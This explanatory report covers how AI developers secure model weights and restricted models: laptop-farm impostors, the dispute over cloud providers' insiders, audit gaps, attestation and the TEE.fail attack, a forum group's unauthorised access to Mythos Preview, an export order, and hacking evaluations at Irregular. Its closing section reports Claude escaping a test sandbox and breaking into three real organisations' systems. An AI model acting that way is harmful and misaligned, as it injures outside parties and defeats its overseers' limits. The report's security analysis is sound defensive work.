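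In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, and charges against a group that had allegedly used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. One victim was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors alleged that somebody overseas had access to a company laptop and files, including export-controlled technical data, from January to April 2024. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme had placed workers at 309 US companies.

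Comparing location records would probably not expose such a worker, because the records match. The company-issued laptop connects from the address on the employee's file, and there is no trip to report. A fully remote employee also has no badge scans to compare. The employer therefore has to verify the worker's identity as well as the location.

A background check at hiring confirms that an identity exists and has a clean history, but not that it belongs to the applicant. In 2024, KnowBe4, a US company that sells security training, hired a North Korean worker who had used a real American's stolen identity to pass a background check and four video interviews. An employer can reduce this risk by having an interviewer compare the applicant's face on a live call with an identity document, and having the same interviewer meet the new employee on the first day.

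References need to be checked with similar care. Prosecutors alleged that when Ding applied to a Chinese start-up programme, he named a Google vice-president as a referee and supplied an email address that Ding had created. An intern at the programme wrote to the address and received a friendly reply. Calling the referee through the employer's main switchboard would have exposed the deception.

The best time to check a remote employee's identity is when the company delivers the laptop, because only then does a remote job require something physical. The company can ask the employee to collect the laptop in person and show identification. A late request to send it to a different address should prompt a phone call. If the company hands over the hardware security key at the same meeting, it ties later logins to someone whose face and identification it has seen. The employee could still give the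 laptop and key to somebody else, so the company has to repeat the check.

After that, the company can hold occasional unannounced video calls, check for remote-control equipment attached to the laptop, and look for employees who share a delivery address or a bank account. KnowBe4 caught its impostor at this stage, when the new laptop began loading malicious software soon after it arrived. An impostor who just does the job well gives fewer signs. And if a laptop farm holds one machine from each of 40 employers, none of them can see that the address is shared. For the few employees who can reach model weights, a meeting in person seems worth the price of a plane ticket.

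### What monitoring costs employees

These checks also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. A log of where someone connects from can reveal a medical appointment, a new partner or a visit to a union office. Some employees may also face more suspicion than others. The US government ended its China Initiative in 2022 after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and a rule that singled out employees with family in China would repeat that mistake inside a company. Applying the same checks to everyone with the same access is fairer and easier to defend.

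US federal law gives employers wide freedom to monitor their own systems, especially with employees' consent. Since 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to give new staff written notice. In the European Union, an employer needs a lawful basis for monitoring and may collect only what its purpose requires. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employer that had read a worker's private messages, the European Court of Human Rights told national courts to consider whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether something less intrusive would have worked.

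Research on electronic monitoring gives employers little reason to track everything their staff do. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined 94 samples of workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that monitoring was associated with somewhat more stress. Workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively. Most of this research concerns software that measures productivity, so it can't settle whether security monitoring deters theft, but it does suggest that keystroke counts and screenshots would be a poor addition to a security programme. A location check requires neither, only a rough location for each login by staff with sensitive access.

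Deleting these records early protects employees' privacy, but it can also remove evidence of a theft before anyone looks for it. Ding's main series of uploads ended on 2 May 2023, and Google did not search for it until the end of December. If Google had deleted its transfer logs after six months, the search would have found none of those uploads. A developer could keep file-transfer records for two years, delete location data much sooner, and require a second person's approval before anyone searches either by name.

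## Model weights on rented servers and the cloud provider's own staff

When Google investigated Linwei Ding, it could search its own logs because it owns its data centres. Anthropic rents many of the servers that run Claude, and other companies' employees guard, repair and replace them. Anthropic's two-party control covers its own staff's requests for weights, but not an Amazon technician who opens a server's casing. Anthropic therefore needs another way to limit what that technician can do, or at least to find out about it.

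### The argument that Anthropic was breaking its own policy

On 18 November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft would offer Claude from its data centres, as Amazon and Google already did. The same day Oliver Habryka, who runs a Californian non-profit called Lightcone Infrastructure, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He had sent the company roughly the same argument a month or two earlier. The RSP is the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic defined its ASL-3 safeguards. The argument has four premises:

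1. Anthropic promised to protect ASL-3 weights against corporate espionage teams.
2. It sends those weights to many ordinary data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to a machine that holds the weights.
4. A competent team with that access could copy them without much difficulty.

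If all four are true, Anthropic is not protected against its own suppliers, and it was probably breaking its policy.

The promise comes from version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers it would defend against, with no exception for companies that host its models. It excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state and the skill to build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that Amazon and Google don't fit this exclusion, because somebody who can open the machine doesn't need an unknown software flaw, and because a list of every organisation with as much hacking ability as Amazon would have well over ten names.

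Habryka inferred where the weights were from the regions where customers could buy Claude. Anthropic has since confirmed the main point, stating in its February 2026 Risk Report that it serves Claude Opus 4.6, an ASL-3 model, through all three companies' clouds.

The premise about executives is a guess about private contracts. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings, or records of physical access that the provider couldn't alter. Even with cameras, he argued, Anthropic could hardly confirm that a given server was in the room the provider claimed. Nobody outside the companies can check this.

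The technical premise is the most contested. Defenders of the cloud companies object that physical access to a server does not necessarily let someone read its data. Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented servers, has no command that lets Amazon's staff read a customer's memory. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap in that claim. But it reviewed only the architecture, and did not test what a team of engineers could do with a server, a set of tools and an executive's permission to take the machine apart. Habryka also pointed to a 2025 paper that Anthropic had published on protecting a model from whoever owns the hardware. Most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres, and he took this as a sign that Anthropic's suppliers did not follow them either.

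He did not think a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent. He complained that Anthropic had promised more than it was doing, though he did not call its choice especially reckless.

In a postscript he guessed that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies', so many ordinary hackers might now be able to reach Claude's weights, but he said he was "really not confident" of this. The best public support for his guess is a 2024 report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, which called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. However, the board was investigating a break-in to Microsoft's email service, not to the machines that run AI models.

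### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's support. Clinton answered by email that the May 2025 revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, likewise said publicly that the threat was out of scope, and he doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

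The two replies are compatible, but accepting both means conceding that the standard is not meant to stop a partner's executives, even if partners may meet it as fully as Anthropic's own systems do. The dispute then depends on whether a Google executive can be an "insider" at Anthropic.

Karnofsky's use of "insider" was consistent with ordinary usage. The US cybersecurity agency CISA defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, and its examples include vendors and repair staff. Karnofsky argued that insiders are hard to stop wherever they work, and that companies already have reasons to keep their number small.

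The wording of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy supports Habryka. Anthropic attached its footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" and dealt with partners in a separate clause on third-party environments. Habryka argued that if a partner's executives counted as insiders, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company without breaching its policy. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threat model, whereas he and others had expected the policy to exclude 50 to 100.

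Karnofsky replied that he did not believe thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights. But the footnote covers access to "systems that process model weights", a much larger category. A technician may be allowed to service a server but not to read what it holds. Karnofsky later wrote that he had meant authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he had asked around and still did not know why the policy's wording was broader. Under his narrower meaning, the exclusion covers fewer people, so the technician is again one of the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop. He guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but said he was not confident.

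Habryka has the better case on the wording. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies the May 2025 exclusion by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model, and that reason doesn't apply to another company's workforce. But Karnofsky is more persuasive about the danger. ASL-3 is meant to guard against would-be weapon makers with basic training, and an Amazon executive who stole Claude to improve Amazon's models would not bring such people much closer to a weapon unless the copy leaked again.

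Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision in the next version. Version 3.0, a rewrite, came out in February 2026, and the list of attackers reappeared in that month's Risk Report. Anthropic again counted corporate spies as in scope and sophisticated insiders as out of scope. It defined sophisticated insiders as "insiders who have" access to systems that process weights, which does not clarify the disputed word.

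In Version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic instead recommends that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all build AI models and rent out servers, so whether a host counted as a threat would depend on whether it had joined. This is advice for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone.

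### Dividing the work between provider and developer

Cloud companies call the division of security work between themselves and their customers "shared responsibility". Roughly, the provider protects the building, the machines and the software that keeps customers' systems separate, and the customer protects whatever it stores or runs there. For an AI model, the division depends on who operates the account that holds the weights.

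| Control | Developer rents servers | Provider sells the model through its own service |
|---|---|---|
| Doors, cameras, repair staff | Provider | Provider |
| Separation between customers on one machine | Provider | Provider |
| Logins to the account with the weights | Developer | Provider |
| Encryption of stored weights | Provider supplies the tool, developer configures it | Provider, on agreed terms |
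| Log of who opened the weights | Developer switches it on and reads it | Provider |
| Emergency access by the provider's engineers | Provider records it, developer must review it | Provider |

A developer still has a lot of security work to do on servers it rents. Anthropic uses cloud policies that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its approved perimeter, and it separates networks of different sensitivity. In October 2024 it also planned to audit its cloud settings regularly and have its security team review changes to infrastructure, according to plans still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). A provider will not normally do this work for a customer, because a mistake such as an engineer making a storage folder public is not a fault in the provider's systems.

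The arrangement is different when Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon copies the developer's model and software into accounts that its Bedrock team operates, and the developer can't log in to them or read their logs. This protects Amazon's customers, who may not want Anthropic to see their prompts. But unless Amazon supplies the records another way, it also prevents Anthropic from comparing the approvals it gave with the times somebody opened the file, which would be the most useful comparison for its own weights.

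Anthropic has to rely on terms instead. According to its ASL-3 report, it requires partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including code review by more than one person, protection against the partner's insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model. This is better evidence for Clinton's reply than the reply itself, because it shows that Anthropic did ask its partners to guard against their own staff. The report does not describe how Anthropic checks that they do. It lists break-ins at offices under physical attacks, but not break-ins at data centres.

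Some work goes undone because the developer and the cloud provider can each reasonably expect the other to do it. When the provider's technician removes a failed server, for instance, the developer may assume that the provider wipes every drive, while the provider may assume that the developer encrypted them. "Bare-metal" rentals, which give the customer the whole machine without the provider's isolation software, move more of this work to the developer, including checks on the firmware that starts the machine. Anthropic added a goal for "platform security" in October 2026, partly because it was using more of these machines.

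### Evidence about controls that the developer cannot see

Amazon hires one auditor and gives the report to all its customers instead of letting each of them send auditors through its buildings. The report is usually a SOC 2, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date, so it would not show whether the provider stopped reviewing access the next day. A Type 2 report covers a period, commonly six or twelve months, and lists the failures that the auditor found.

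Even a Type 2 report is mostly based on samples. Suppose a provider's engineers entered customer systems 1,000 times in a year, ten of them without approval. An auditor who examined 25 entries at random would have about a 78 per cent chance of missing all ten. That may be tolerable for payroll systems, but where the systems hold model weights, one of those ten entries could be the theft. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic anticipated "a sampling-based audit" of whether its own controls worked, which could miss rare failures in the same way.

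An AI developer's SOC 2 report can treat its cloud provider's controls in one of two ways. Under the inclusive method, the developer's auditor examines the relevant controls at both companies, which requires the provider to cooperate and sign its own statement. Under the carve-out method, the auditor excludes the provider's controls, and the developer lists the ones it assumes are in place. Carve-outs are normal with large cloud companies because few customers have the bargaining power to get anything else. A clean opinion in a carve-out report therefore gives the reader no information about the provider's technicians.

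The provider's report lists controls that customers must run themselves, such as removing old accounts, protecting encryption keys and reading alerts. The auditor assumes that customers do these things and does not check. This list is probably the most useful part of the report for anyone looking for gaps.

Providers also sell more direct evidence of what their staff do. Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log entry when a Google employee accesses their data, with a reason and the country of the employee's office. With Access Approval, the customer can require Google to ask first. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox works similarly. Both companies make exceptions, such as for certain legal demands, and Microsoft also exempts some emergencies. Customers have to switch these features on. A more basic weakness is that the provider writes the log, so it is likely to reveal access by a curious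 or careless engineer, but not by a team that an executive has told to keep its work out of the records.

Logs can still reveal a failure that the provider has missed. The 2023 break-in to Microsoft's email service was discovered because the US State Department, a customer, noticed odd patterns in a record of which messages had been opened. Hackers linked to China had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and were using it to forge logins that Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine. The department had written its own alert using a detailed log that Microsoft then provided only to customers who paid extra.

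### A copy that two clean reports miss

Suppose a developer has a clean Type 2 report for January to December. Its auditor found that two people approved every sampled request for weights, but the audit excluded the cloud provider's controls. The provider has its own clean Type 2 report, for October to September. Its auditor found that engineers entered customer systems only with an approved repair ticket, and that the provider sent a record of each entry to customers who had turned on this notification.

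In April the developer starts using servers in a new region, but nobody switches the feature on there. In July one of those servers keeps crashing. A provider engineer gets a ticket approved, saves the contents of the server's memory to diagnose the fault, and attaches the file to the ticket. The file, which includes the model's weights, is now in the provider's repair system, where 300 support staff can open it.

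Each company's control worked. The engineer had an approved ticket, and no one used a developer account to open the weights. The provider's report made the developer responsible for switching on the record, but the developer's auditor had reason to test this only if the developer had copied that item into its own list of controls. If the same thing had happened in November, the provider's report would not have covered the month. Providers usually fill such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed, so the auditor is again relying on inquiry.

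To find the gap, somebody has to compare the provider's list of customer controls with the developer's own list and check who performs each item in each region. The developer can then ask the provider to open a harmless support session on a test server in the new region. If no record of the session arrives, or nobody asks about it, the control is not working there.

Procurement rules could give developers more leverage over providers. In 2023 Anthropic proposed that governments require two-party control and secure software development from both AI companies and cloud providers that want public contracts. Anthropic expected these requirements to work almost like regulation of the whole market, because so many developers rent from the same few American companies.

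### Asking the chip instead of the provider

Companies have long encrypted stored files and network traffic. Weights are exposed while a model runs, because the chips must decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps them in a protected part of the machine that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Remote attestation is the procedure by which a distant developer checks that the protection is on before it sends the key. A typical sequence goes like this:

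1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate that identifies it as genuine.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, keeps the decryption key on its own key server, and lists the "fingerprints" of the software it has approved. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a program, and changing one character of the program changes it.
3. The rented machine starts, and the chip computes the fingerprints of what it has loaded.
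4. The key server sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the fingerprints and a new public key, whose private half never leaves the protected area.
5. The key server checks the certificate, the signature and the fingerprints. It also checks the random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
6. If everything matches, the key server locks the decryption key with the new public key and sends it. Only the protected area can unlock it and open the weights.

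Large models also need specialised AI chips, so the main processor and each of those chips must pass a check and encrypt what they send each other.

In the invented case above, the engineer's memory file would have contained scrambled data. The developer would not have had to trust the provider's log, because a machine with altered software would never have received the key. An auditor can test this control from anywhere by changing one line of the approved program and confirming that the key server does not release the key to it.

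A successful check shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software, but not that the software is secure. If the approved program writes the weights to an ordinary disk whenever it crashes, its fingerprint still matches and the weights leak. Two-party review of the program therefore matters as much as before, and so does control over who can add a fingerprint to the approved list.

Attestation also does not stop a determined attacker who has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. They placed a device, built for under $1,000, between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret signing keys from fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can forge the chip's report. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protection for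 AI chips, because an attacker can use a forged report to get a key server to send its secrets to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, do not count physical attacks of this kind among the threats their products defend against.

The attack needs physical access and control of the machine's operating software. A provider's espionage team would have both, so TEE.fail supports Habryka's claim that hardware access is enough, even against stronger defences than he assumed. A developer can make the attack harder by accepting reports only from chips it registered when the provider installed them, so that a forger can't use a key taken from another machine. The provider could still take the key from a registered chip. Confidential computing is still worth having because it limits the threat to the few people who can tamper with hardware unnoticed, rather than anyone with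 administrative access.

### Use with frontier models in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* included confidential computing among its priorities, and OpenAI called for AI chips that let weights stay encrypted until they reach the chip. The best-known deployments since then protect users' data rather than weights. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models in attested hardware so that Google's staff should not be able to read what people send. Google also offers Gemini on servers in customers' buildings, with Nvidia's confidential computing. In that case Google's weights, like Anthropic's, are on machines that someone else can physically access.

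There is little public evidence that confidential computing protects Claude's weights in the big commercial clouds. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls, and confidential computing is not among them, but this is weak evidence because the company redacted the part of the appendix just before the list. Claude runs on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, and each design needs its own form of attestation, so a finished system for one design would not cover every copy of the weights.

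Anthropic has publicly described a related check. By October 2026, a prototype on its live systems could test whether Claude's answers came from a particular set of weights, and Anthropic was signing all of its internal token traffic (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). It had already found one rare, harmless glitch through the signatures. A check like this could expose a provider or an intruder who swapped in an altered model, but not a thief who copied the weights and left the original running.

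## Contractors, foreign staff and Anthropic's access lists in 2026

Anyone with an account that can query a model may be able to misuse it without stealing its weights, and contractors, customers and employees all need such accounts. Two events in 2026 tested whether Anthropic knew who was using its most capable models. In April, members of an online forum were reportedly using a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, and the company could not tell which of its users were foreign.

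### The forum group and Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

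Anthropic confirmed much less than this to CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Most of the other details come from one unnamed person, although the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026).

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a vendor's computing environment | Anthropic's spokesperson |
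| Anthropic had detected no breach outside that environment | Anthropic's spokesperson |
| The group could use the model in April | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
| The group got in on 7 April | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The same source |

The date of access is the best-supported of the unconfirmed details. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* puts the access "just days after" the release, but also says the group had used the model since its launch. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) attributes the date of 7 April to the group. News outlets also differ on whether Anthropic responded on 21 or 22 April, probably because its spokesperson sent them the same statement on different days.

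One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly got in with that person's credentials. To find the model, the group guessed its web address from the pattern that Anthropic had used for other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI, reportedly made the guess easier. None of these outlets reports that the group copied the weights, so the case doesn't show whether Anthropic's two-party control over them works.

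The press appears to have found the intrusion before Anthropic did. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, and the group could still demonstrate its access two weeks after getting in. A security team that had noticed would normally have closed the account, though it might have left it open for a while to watch the intruders. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape detection. Monitoring that looks only for dangerous questions would miss such use, but a daily check of the model's users against the list of people allowed to use it could still reveal it.

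Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. In April, VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in or whether the group had lost access.

### Why an unpublished address is no control

The public accounts are consistent with two explanations. The contractor's employee may have had permission to test Mythos Preview, in which case the server correctly accepted the login, and the failure was that other people could use that login. Or the employee may have had permission only for other models, in which case the server should have refused the requests. The second explanation fits the reports better, because an authorised tester would not normally have to guess the address.

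Suppose a developer builds each address from the model's name, a release stage and a date. The public announcement reveals the name. With five plausible stages and 30 dates, there are 150 addresses to try, and a program that tries one per second finishes in two and a half minutes. A long random address would be much harder to guess, but every legitimate user would have a copy in their code, browser history or screenshots. The developer also can't withdraw an address from one person without changing it for everyone.

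Kyars (2026), a blogger, compares the proper control to a door that won't open for the wrong badge, even if the visitor knows where the door is. Zero trust also requires that knowing a model's address not be enough to gain access, so the server should check each account's permission for each model. An auditor can test this by logging in with a contractor account that has permission only for an older model, then requesting the restricted model at its correct address.

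The server should also record refusals, since 150 failed guesses from one contractor's account would be an obvious warning. It should give the same reply whether the address is wrong or the account lacks permission, so that a guesser can't learn which address is real.

Even a perfect access check lets in everyone on the access list. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and said a leak was "bound to happen". If each of 2,000 people independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in each month, the chance of at least one leak in any month would be about 86 per cent. With 50 people it would be about 5 per cent. But the reported leak came through a contractor that tests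 models, so shortening the list of partner companies would not have prevented it.

### The life of a contractor account

Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to evaluate one model for three months, and a tester at the firm needs an account. An employee of the developer, usually called the sponsor, requests the account and records the tester's name, the model, the purpose and the end date. A second employee approves the request. Each tester needs separate approval because, if the developer approved only the firm, it wouldn't know which people it had let in.

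The developer next ties the account to the tester and to a device. It checks the tester's identity on a live call, since impostors can get jobs at contractors as easily as at AI companies. It then issues a hardware security key and either supplies a laptop or registers the tester's own. These steps stop the tester's friends from logging in with a borrowed password, but friends could still ask the tester to type in their questions, so someone also has to review how the account is used.

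The sponsor confirms at set intervals that the tester still needs each permission. These reviews are good at finding forgotten accounts but slow to find misuse. The forum group reportedly used Mythos Preview for 14 days before Bloomberg's article, so even a monthly review could have come too late.

Removing access is harder for contractors than for employees. When a contract tester quits, the outside firm knows that day, but the developer's staff database may never have listed the tester. It is safest for the account to expire unless the sponsor renews it. If it expires every 30 days, a tester whose departure nobody reports keeps access for at most 30 days. An auditor checking removals needs the outside firm's list of leavers as well as the developer's.

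A shared account, such as one login for all 12 testers at the firm, defeats each of these steps.

| Step | One account per tester | One account for 12 testers |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The sponsor approves a person | The sponsor approves a firm |
| Binding | One key and one laptop | A password that 12 people know |
| Review | Does this tester still need access? | Somebody at the firm always does |
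| Removal | Closing it affects one person | Closing it stops 11 others working |
| Log | Identifies the tester | Identifies only the firm |

Shared accounts also make intruders harder to notice. If testers in five cities use the same login, a connection from a sixth city attracts little attention. A personal account becomes a shared one when its owner lends it out, which is roughly what the forum member is said to have done. If one person's account sends requests from four places for 20 hours a day, the developer should phone its owner. The cause may be an overnight automated test, which is easy to check.

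### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received a government directive to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

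The order arose from a dispute over Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software flaws that it should have declined to look for. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could also find them. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the government had given no official explanation by 18 June, when a bipartisan group of House members asked for one.

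Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

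The order, as Anthropic described it, did not cover the older Mythos Preview, but access to that model still became uneven. Citing Bloomberg, Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reported that Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access, while Anthropic told the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which it had invited to join Glasswing, that the agency would not get access. It was unclear outside the company how Anthropic was deciding who got access, which made its access list hard to audit.

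### How access inside the United States can be an export

US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule exists because an engineer who learns in California how to make a restricted chip can carry that knowledge abroad without shipping anything. The rules normally exempt permanent residents (green-card holders). Anthropic's summary of the order refers to "any foreign national" and does not mention green-card holders, so it is unclear whether the exemption applied.

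This idea is harder to apply to Claude, because the user receives answers while the weights stay on the server. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It warned that deemed exports could include indirect use, such as when a foreign contractor uses a company tool that forwards requests to Claude.

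### The records that compliance requires

To cut off only foreign nationals, a developer has to connect records that separate departments usually keep. It must know each person's citizenship and immigration status, which accounts they hold, and which models they can reach through those accounts, internal tools or AI agents.

For employees, the first three are manageable. A US employer already has to check that new staff may work in the country, although its login system probably can't read the result. Working out who uses each internal tool takes longer. If a company has 200 tools that can call a restricted model, and each takes ten minutes to check, the job takes about 33 hours. Finishing in 90 minutes would require 23 people working at once.

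Individual users at customer companies are even harder to identify. A business may connect 500 engineers to Claude through a single API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's software. Anthropic can see which business sent a request, but only the business can know which engineer typed it. The engineer's location doesn't establish nationality, because a foreign engineer can connect from Texas and an American can connect from Paris.

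Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace which users and systems could reach the two models, including through model aliases and settings that switch models automatically. It also advised them to record when access ended and which model replaced the suspended one. An auditor could then search the logs for any later request to the suspended models.

Switching off a model for all customers is disruptive, but it is much easier to check than removing foreign employees' access, because a request from any customer account should fail. Checking that those employees have lost access requires a log of internal use, including use by agents they started. Anthropic's logs of internal AI use had gaps in 2026, so the company might not have been able to prove full compliance.

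Collecting nationality records in advance also creates new risks for a developer. US law restricts employment discrimination based on citizenship, and a database of passports would attract thieves. The login system needs only a yes or no on whether a person may use each restricted model, so access to the documents can be limited to a few trained staff.

### Effects on research and safety work

Anthropic has not published how many employees lost access or which projects stopped. Some safety work on Fable 5 continued during the suspension. Anthropic reproduced the Amazon researchers' technique and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested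 both the old and new safeguards.

The order put outside testing at greater risk. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and the order's wording would have barred its British staff from continuing. Anthropic has not said whether they had to stop. Foreign Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5, which they had been using to find flaws in their own software, and the approval of 26 June did not restore it.

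Removing staff suddenly can also weaken a developer's other controls. Suppose ten engineers can approve one another's requests for model weights, and four of them lose access because they are foreign nationals. Each remaining engineer then has five possible approvers instead of nine, so the team may rely more on emergency access. Safety monitoring also suffers if everyone who knows how to read a model's safety logs loses access.

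A developer can rehearse for such an order with a harmless test model. It would pick a tenth of its staff at random, order their access removed without warning, and time how long it takes before none of them can reach the model by any route. During the drill, it would also check that somebody can still approve requests, read alerts and shut the model down.

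## Safety tests run on a partner's servers: Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic pays outside firms to test how well its unreleased models can hack. Some of these firms run the tests in their own computing environments, so Anthropic depends on their staff to keep a capable model away from real targets. One of them, the Tel Aviv firm Irregular, has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that a test environment at Irregular had been open to the internet without either company knowing. Claude had used the connection to break into the systems of three real organisations.

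The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic runs them without the filters that stop customers from using Claude to hack, because it wants to measure what the model can do. The sandbox therefore has to protect everyone outside it. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but nobody had made sure this was true.

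### From the first break-in to disclosure

Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own hacking tests because OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a sandbox and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A transcript records the model's reasoning, its actions and the results for one run. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The January incident comes from a later correction, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

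| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known break-in, which Anthropic finds only in August |
| April | Earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic discloses in July |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations |
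| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them Claude had reached the three organisations, and in four of those six it had attacked the same one. Anthropic found all six within about a day, so the evidence had been there to find. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so it could not have relied on victims to report them.

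Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents three days after identifying them, with a weekend in between. Anthropic had already stopped its own tests, but Irregular also tests models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has said whether any of those tests ran over the weekend. A contract could require either side to report a suspected open connection within an hour, before anyone has worked out what the model did with it.

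The search behind the figure of 141,006 was not exhaustive. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while assembling files for the evaluation group METR, and found the January break-in among them, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

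Comparing the transcripts under review with the log of requests to the model could probably have revealed the omission sooner, because that log should contain requests from every run, wherever the run's transcript ends up.

### Why nobody noticed

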